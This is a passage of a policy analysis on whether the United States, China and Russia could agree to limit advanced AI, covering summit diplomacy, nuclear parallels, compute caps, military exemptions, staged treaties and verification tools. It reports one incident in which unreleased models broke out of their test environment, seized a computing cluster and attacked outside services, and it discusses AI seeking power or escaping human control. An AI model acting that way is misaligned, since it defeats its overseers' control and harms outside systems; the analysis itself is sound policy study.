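Later that day the three presidents held their first three-way summit. Their joint text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons. It does not mention AI. The leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that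 Putin conceded the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it.

Nuclear diplomacy is also going badly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, but China has only a little over 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and so has less reason to accept limits, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). These governments have decades of practice in counting missiles, so if they cannot agree on nuclear limits, they are unlikely to agree soon on limits for AI, which are harder to check.

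The most substantial news about military AI came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne carried the Reuters report as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Under one description, humans must take part in every military decision, so neither army could use a drone that picks its own target. Under the other, the rule covers only major operations, so a general could approve an offensive and leave thousands of individual strikes to software. Bessent later said that no "major military operation" should start without a human, which suggests the weaker rule. Both armed forces probably follow that rule already.

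Bessent's account also comes from only one side. There is no known joint text of the understanding, and Beijing does not appear to have published its own version. By contrast, the two governments issued matching statements in September. Neither side can easily hold the other to an agreement that one finance minister describes from memory.

Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A rule about human involvement can coexist with a race, since it restricts how armies use AI but not whether they develop better systems.

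Neither government appears to have reported a formal session of the new dialogue by early December, although both had promised one in or by November. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They are expected to discuss trade, including tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that Washington had stripped down the G20 agenda and saw the summit mainly as an occasion for that meeting. Putin has said he might attend the summit.

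### What China says about losing control

Chinese official texts give more weight to the danger of uncontrolled AI than current American ones do. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, warns that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says AI must always remain under human control and that major countries in particular should be prudent in developing military AI.

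China's Global AI Governance Initiative gives equal weight to development and security, and asserts that all countries have an equal right to develop AI. It opposes forming exclusive blocs and using technological monopolies to hold other countries back, a position plainly aimed at American chip controls. In July 2025 China followed it with an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The plan promotes shared safety standards and wider access to AI but, like the Initiative, does not propose stopping AI research.

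At Davos in January 2025, Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence. On that view, safety measures exist so that development can go faster.

Still, supporters of a ban can base an argument on "human control." If nobody can control a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, a government that insists on human control should oppose building one. China's government has not drawn that conclusion in public, and it could just as well decide that its own engineers will find a way to control one.

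China's interest in cooperation may also reflect self-interest, since it is behind the United States in AI and would gain from anything that slowed the United States down. Xi's appeals would be more convincing if he offered to give something up, such as by capping Chinese companies' training runs. But Washington has never tested him by proposing such a limit.

### Russia's answer

Putin has addressed the idea of stopping AI research more directly than the American or Chinese leaders. He told the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson in February 2024 that it was impossible to stop research in AI or genetics, just as it had once been impossible to stop the use of gunpowder. He added that countries would reach an agreement once they recognised a threat from uncontrolled development, as the nuclear powers had done when they saw that their weapons could destroy humanity.

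The nuclear comparison is less encouraging than it may seem, because the first agreements came long after the first bombs and limited weapons that states could count and were allowed to keep. An agreement on superintelligence might be too late if it came only after somebody had built it.

Russia's national AI strategy, which Putin approved in 2019 and revised in 2024, shows a similar attitude. The 2019 text described universal or "strong" AI as a difficult scientific problem whose solution could have both good and bad consequences, but it made support for AI research one of its main tasks so that Russia would not fall behind. Putin has also called a Western monopoly on AI unacceptable and complained that Western models are biased against Russian culture.

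Russia has been more hostile than China to international rules on military AI. In December 2024 only Russia and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain, which called for little more than further discussion. There is no sign that Russia is part of the US-China dialogue.

### Which reasons do they give?

Governments' public statements only partly match the argument from military rivalry. According to that argument, governments will refuse limits because they want the military advantage and cannot trust their rivals to stop.

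| Reason for resisting limits | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | Prominent in strategy documents | Rarely given | Implied by Putin's talk of leadership |
| Distrust of rivals | Chinese models as a cyber threat | American blocs and monopolies | Western dominance of AI |
| Economic interest | Regulation would stifle innovation | Growth and an equal right to develop | Fear of falling behind |
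| Doubt about the danger | Yes, from Trump himself | No, official texts describe it | Partly, as a matter for later |

The United States has justified its refusals mainly by citing the need to protect innovation and by doubting the danger. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). China signed the closing declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States did not, and Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

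That last objection is to international authority over AI, not to every kind of verification. In the same week, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, although the country had rejected inspections under that convention in 2001.

Economic and military motives are hard to separate because the same models have both economic and military uses. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls technological dominance a national security imperative, and Berkowitz notes that Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is to beat China. A president who talks about innovation at a trade summit may also be thinking about war. Governments also have little reason to announce that they want a military lead, particularly when another country is hosting them.

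Distrust over verification has hardly come up. The nuclear powers argued over inspections for a test ban, but nobody has begun to negotiate inspections of AI research because no government has proposed a limit to inspect. The diplomatic record is therefore not evidence that weak verification prevents a ban. So far the obstacle comes before verification, since Washington refuses to consider limits and Beijing and Moscow have not proposed any.

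American policy has also changed faster than the military balance. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States and China both signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. A month later the United States voted for the UN resolution on autonomous weapons. By the end of 2025 it had refused to sign the Paris declaration and voted against a similar UN resolution. China was a military rival throughout, and the main change was in who was president. A later president could change the policy again, but would then have to persuade Beijing that the new policy would outlast the next election.

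## Could a narrower or staged agreement succeed where a full ban fails?

None of the three great powers has offered to halt AI research, but they might accept a more limited agreement. Some of the alternatives would require giving up less military strength, some would be easier to check, and others would protect a state from being the only one to stop. None of them would make it much easier to punish a great power that cheats.

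### Banning only superintelligence

A ban limited to superintelligence is attractive because armed forces could keep their drones, targeting software and the general models they already run. They would give up only a system that might destroy its owner.

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector can safely test for. Their draft treaty therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A narrower treaty would need a similar rule, but it could set the limits higher.

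Higher limits are easier to verify. If negotiators raised the ceiling on training from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a hidden site with 1,000 H100 chips would need more than three years to exceed it, instead of 12 days. Even 10,000 chips would need about four months, and inspectors have a fair chance of finding a site that size. But the treaty would lose much of its safety margin. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the higher ceiling would immediately allow abilities that would take about four years of algorithmic progress to reach under the lower one.

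A military planner could train the strongest model the treaty allowed, stockpile chips and wait for better algorithms. The planner would also want a loose definition of narrow AI. If the treaty licensed training runs above its size limit for safe uses, as the MIRI draft does, every defence ministry would have a run to propose for a licence.

### How a military exemption could shelter forbidden research

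Negotiators could go further and exempt military AI altogether. The MIRI draft allows only lighter checks at sensitive sites, and defence ministries might well demand a broader exemption. The Council of Europe's AI convention already exempts national defence.

Suppose a treaty lets the United States and China each run 20,000 H100 chips in declared military data centres, where they may train any model that serves a "specific military task". Inspectors can count the chips and read the power meters, but they can't see the code or the models.

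This exemption would make the treaty much easier to sign. It would let generals keep the AI they want and intelligence agencies keep their secrets. Each president could say the treaty stopped a dangerous commercial race without restricting the armed forces.

A year later, one of the defence ministries starts work on a model to plan supply convoys. The model has to read reports, write software that connects old databases, and change its plans when an attack destroys a bridge. The engineers find that a larger general-purpose model does all of this better, so they train one with 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the civilian ceiling. At full speed this takes about two months. They also hire researchers who lost their jobs because of the ban and who develop better training methods as part of the project. The finished model plans convoys very well, but it can also find software flaws and do AI research.

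The methods for finding secret projects would all fail, because this project would be legal and declared. Inspectors would find the chips where they should be and power readings that matched the declared training, and whistleblowers would have no violation to reveal. The rival could work this out too, and would start its own convoy model if it hadn't already. The race would then continue in military laboratories, with less public scrutiny than the companies had faced.

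Limiting the size of the exemption wouldn't help much, because even 32 H100s could reach the civilian ceiling in a year. A safer exemption would let armed forces use their existing models for any purpose but not train new ones. Inspectors would have to confirm that military chips were not being used for training, but that would bring foreign inspectors back into secret data centres, which is what the generals wanted to avoid.

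### Capping training runs without restricting research

A treaty that capped large training runs but did not restrict research would omit the part of a ban that is hardest to verify. Inspectors would track chips and training runs and would have no reason to interview scientists or read unpublished papers. States also have more experience with this kind of limit than with limits on research.

The obvious way to exploit such a cap would be to spend heavily on better algorithms. This would be legal, and much of the work could be done on a few chips. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after just over six years a training run at the cap could match one that would have needed a thousand times as much compute at the start. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says that efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At a tenfold rate, the same gain would take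 three years.

Governments could keep lowering the cap on training compute to offset algorithmic progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, governments would have to cut the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in about four years to hold AI at a constant level. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days either the United States or China could veto the change. A state with better secret algorithms would have good reason to use its veto, because each permitted training run would be more useful to it than to its rival. If the treaty gave inspectors no access to research, the rival might not know the reason for the veto.

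A cap would probably still slow progress, since engineers could not test their ideas at full scale. Nobody knows by how much.

### Promises that wait for a trigger

A government that fears stopping alone could agree to a treaty that binds nobody until the United States, China and perhaps Russia have all ratified it. This would remove the risk of halting while a rival openly continues its research, but a rival could still ratify the treaty and cheat. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has a similar condition and is still not in force thirty years later.

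Waiting for the others to join would also give each power an incentive to finish its largest possible training run before the treaty took effect, because the MIRI draft lets people keep running models that predate it. A government could also sign early to look responsible while hoping that someone else would hold out.

Another kind of promise takes effect only when a warning sign appears. Governments might find this easy to accept, because it requires nothing of them now. This kind of promise also weakens the claim that AI is a military asset, since by the time it took effect, leaders would have seen evidence that they could not control AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes a scenario that begins after such a warning.

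An agreement to halt research after a warning incident would require governments to agree that one had occurred. In July 2026, according to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of their test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Some people would call that a warning, but while it helped bring about a voluntary accord among American companies, it did not lead to a halt. A planner who wanted research to continue could argue that every incident fell just short of the agreed threshold, or could classify the evidence.

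The signs would also be hard to verify, because they would probably appear first inside a company or military laboratory with a strong motive to hide them. Inspectors could count chips much more easily than they could confirm frightening test results. Scher and colleagues add that a late halt would need stricter controls, because inspectors would also have to watch how people used the dangerous models that already existed.

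### Pacing automated research

The most prominent conditional proposal of 2026 concerns AI that does AI research. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported on the need for a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

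In a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Such a framework could reduce commercial pressure, but it would not by itself bind Chinese companies or any country's armed forces.

IFP tried to turn the employees' request into a policy. It proposes that experts decide in advance which kinds of automated research would be too risky. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as running existing models for more customers, building new applications, making AI safer or strengthening society's defences. IFP stresses that AI might still improve much faster under this system than it does today.

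An army would therefore lose far less from pacing than from a research ban. Armed forces would keep receiving better models and might get more help in using them. But inspectors would have to find out how much research the AI systems were doing and how each company was using its computing power. This work is internal, and a company can describe it in several ways. For example, a planner could label a project that taught models to find software flaws as cyber defence and keep the results for attack.

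IFP's plan also includes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. IFP thinks these steps could, in the best case, extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years, which would give the United States time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. A Chinese planner could reasonably object that the United States was offering to slow down only once it was too far ahead for China to catch up.

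### Entering by stages

Staged entry lets governments test each other before they risk much. Scher and colleagues describe one path to their full agreement, though they call this path a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The last column of the table below adds ways a planner might exploit each stage.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do | How a planner might exploit it |
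|---|---|---|
| 1. First transparency | Promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; begin tracking chips and researching verification | Sign, and change nothing |
| 2. Regular disclosure | Exchange confidential yearly reports on high-consequence systems and data centres; give notice of major training runs | Omit secret sites, and add the rival's sites to a target list |
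| 3. Commitments and tests | Negotiate the limits and try out inspection methods | Learn what inspectors miss, and hide chips there |
| 4. Full agreement | Apply the limits on chips, training and research | Cheat in secret |
| 5. Preparation | Work on alignment and the other dangers of superintelligence | Pass off forbidden work as safety research |
| 6. Superintelligence | Build it with safeguards in place | Copy it, or try to seize control |

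The main strength of this approach is that no government has to make a large sacrifice on trust. The first two stages are close to what diplomats are already doing. The US-China dialogue and incident channel could grow into regular disclosure, and a written version of the November understanding on human control would fit in the first stage.

Its main weakness is delay. Nothing in the first two stages slows research. If the first three stages took two years each, six years would pass before any limit applied, and by then AI might need only a small fraction of today's compute. Chips would also keep spreading. Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but governments may build them as they realise what superintelligence would mean for their power.

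A staged rule can cause similar problems after a treaty takes effect. As an alternative to a single 120-day deadline for declaring chips, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could deal with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors could then start with the sites that are easiest to find, but Scher and colleagues admit that states would also have more opportunity to hide smaller ones.

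### A joint project

The great powers could build advanced AI together instead of stopping. If every member owned the result, no member would fall behind by giving up its own project. Baruch's proposed atomic authority was based on a similar idea.

Scher and colleagues reject a joint project as a substitute for a halt, because an international laboratory would have no better way to control a superintelligence than a national one. But they include a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution among the possible conditions for lifting the halt.

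Members of a joint laboratory would still want proof that the others had no secret project at home, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips and undeclared research. They would also have to stop members from stealing the shared model. A member government could send loyal scientists to learn the best methods and bring them back to a national team. The host country would have a further advantage, because its soldiers could seize the building once the model became useful.

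*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone. The project would have a board with binding authority, set thresholds at which work must pause, and keep open the option of abandoning the race. One team would develop ways to verify a possible international agreement, and another would follow rivals' progress and prepare for diplomacy. Many of these features would also suit a joint project, but in a purely American one they would do little to reassure China, because only Americans could decide to pause or know whether work had paused. The verification team would be the most likely to help a later treaty.

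### Building the tools first

Governments could fund verification tools before they reach an agreement. This would address the claim that no state can check whether its rivals have stopped, without requiring anyone to give up research. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that AI arms control will fail without ways to check commitments, and suggests that Australia could help provide them.

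IFP reports that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, even on an optimistic count. It wants the US government and AI companies to form a consortium that would set goals, fund engineers and give them hardware to experiment on. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions, a small fraction of what the Pentagon wants to spend on AI computing.

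IFP proposes a contest in which each team would get a small computing cluster and sign mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. The contest would provide some of the missing evidence on how well inspections work against people trying to defeat them. Engineers would then combine the best methods in a pilot data centre that outsiders could fully check.

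Project Vela, which the American research agency ARPA ran to develop ways of monitoring the 1963 nuclear test ban, is a good precedent for this kind of government investment. IFP wants ARPA's successor, DARPA, to do the same for AI. Scher and colleagues also recommend starting with simpler steps, such as pilot projects using satellite data and agreements to share the locations of large data centres.

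An early start matters because some tools will take years to develop. Drawing on earlier estimates, Scher and colleagues expect strong monitoring features built into chips to take two to five years. Adding them to existing chips might take another one to two years if governments had already located the chips.

A planner could use the research to learn how to evade inspectors, but it is better to discover a weakness in a contest than after signing a treaty. The more serious problem is that Beijing may not trust equipment that only Americans have tested. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust, and considers verification based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. Its twelve authors include Chinese scholars and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies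 spread.

### Cooperation without trust or a slowdown

Several writers think governments should stop trying to limit the race and cooperate on accidents instead. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du accept that both governments face a prisoner's dilemma, but argue that the United States has a security interest in working with China on safety, even without trusting China, sharing its frontier models or slowing down. An AI-driven cyber incident could spread through shared software and supply chains, so both countries would gain from containing it early.

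Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, makes a similar case for an early-warning system. A few states own nuclear weapons and keep them in known places under a chain of command, while AI models spread more like a disease. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang thinks a crisis hotline between two capitals does not suit this problem, and says the new incident channel amounts for now to an open line between Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng.

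Other governments and companies want somewhat more. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog.

An agreement to report AI accidents would avoid almost all of the military objection to a ban, because a state could share a warning about a runaway program and continue its research. Inspectors would have little to verify, although a state could withhold its most embarrassing incidents or study a rival's reports for weaknesses. But reporting would not help after the kind of accident that supporters of a ban fear, one from which nobody could recover.

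### Would small steps help or hinder a ban?

Supporters of a full halt think partial measures may create a false sense of safety while the dangerous research continues. Scher and colleagues grant that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be long enough. They also argue that anyone who waits for a clearer warning may act too late.

People who favour modest rules reply that governments will not agree to a full halt, and that asking for one could prevent agreements they might actually reach. At the Reykjavik summit, a demand to limit research helped prevent a much larger deal, which supports this view. Similarly, a Chinese demand to halt AI research could end the new dialogue before it produces a working system for reporting incidents.

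IFP also warns that if voters become alarmed before governments have a considered response, politicians may resort to crude measures such as bans on data centres. It adds that without better verification tools, "pacing" could become "a euphemism for pausing". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly supports preparing the tools now, because otherwise countries may be unable to coordinate or may have to use much worse methods.

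Nuclear test bans offer evidence both for and against a staged approach. Governments could agree on the partial ban of 1963 because it left out underground tests, and negotiators later built on the experience. But the partial ban may also have eased public pressure for a complete one, which took another 33 years to negotiate.

A partial agreement could help or hinder a later ban, depending on its terms. A register of AI chips, a tested way to measure data centres' power use, or a practice of announcing training runs would make a later ban easier to verify, even if the first agreement set no limits. Under a military exemption, states would build large laboratories with secret models, skilled staff and powerful defenders in government, and a later treaty would have to close those laboratories.
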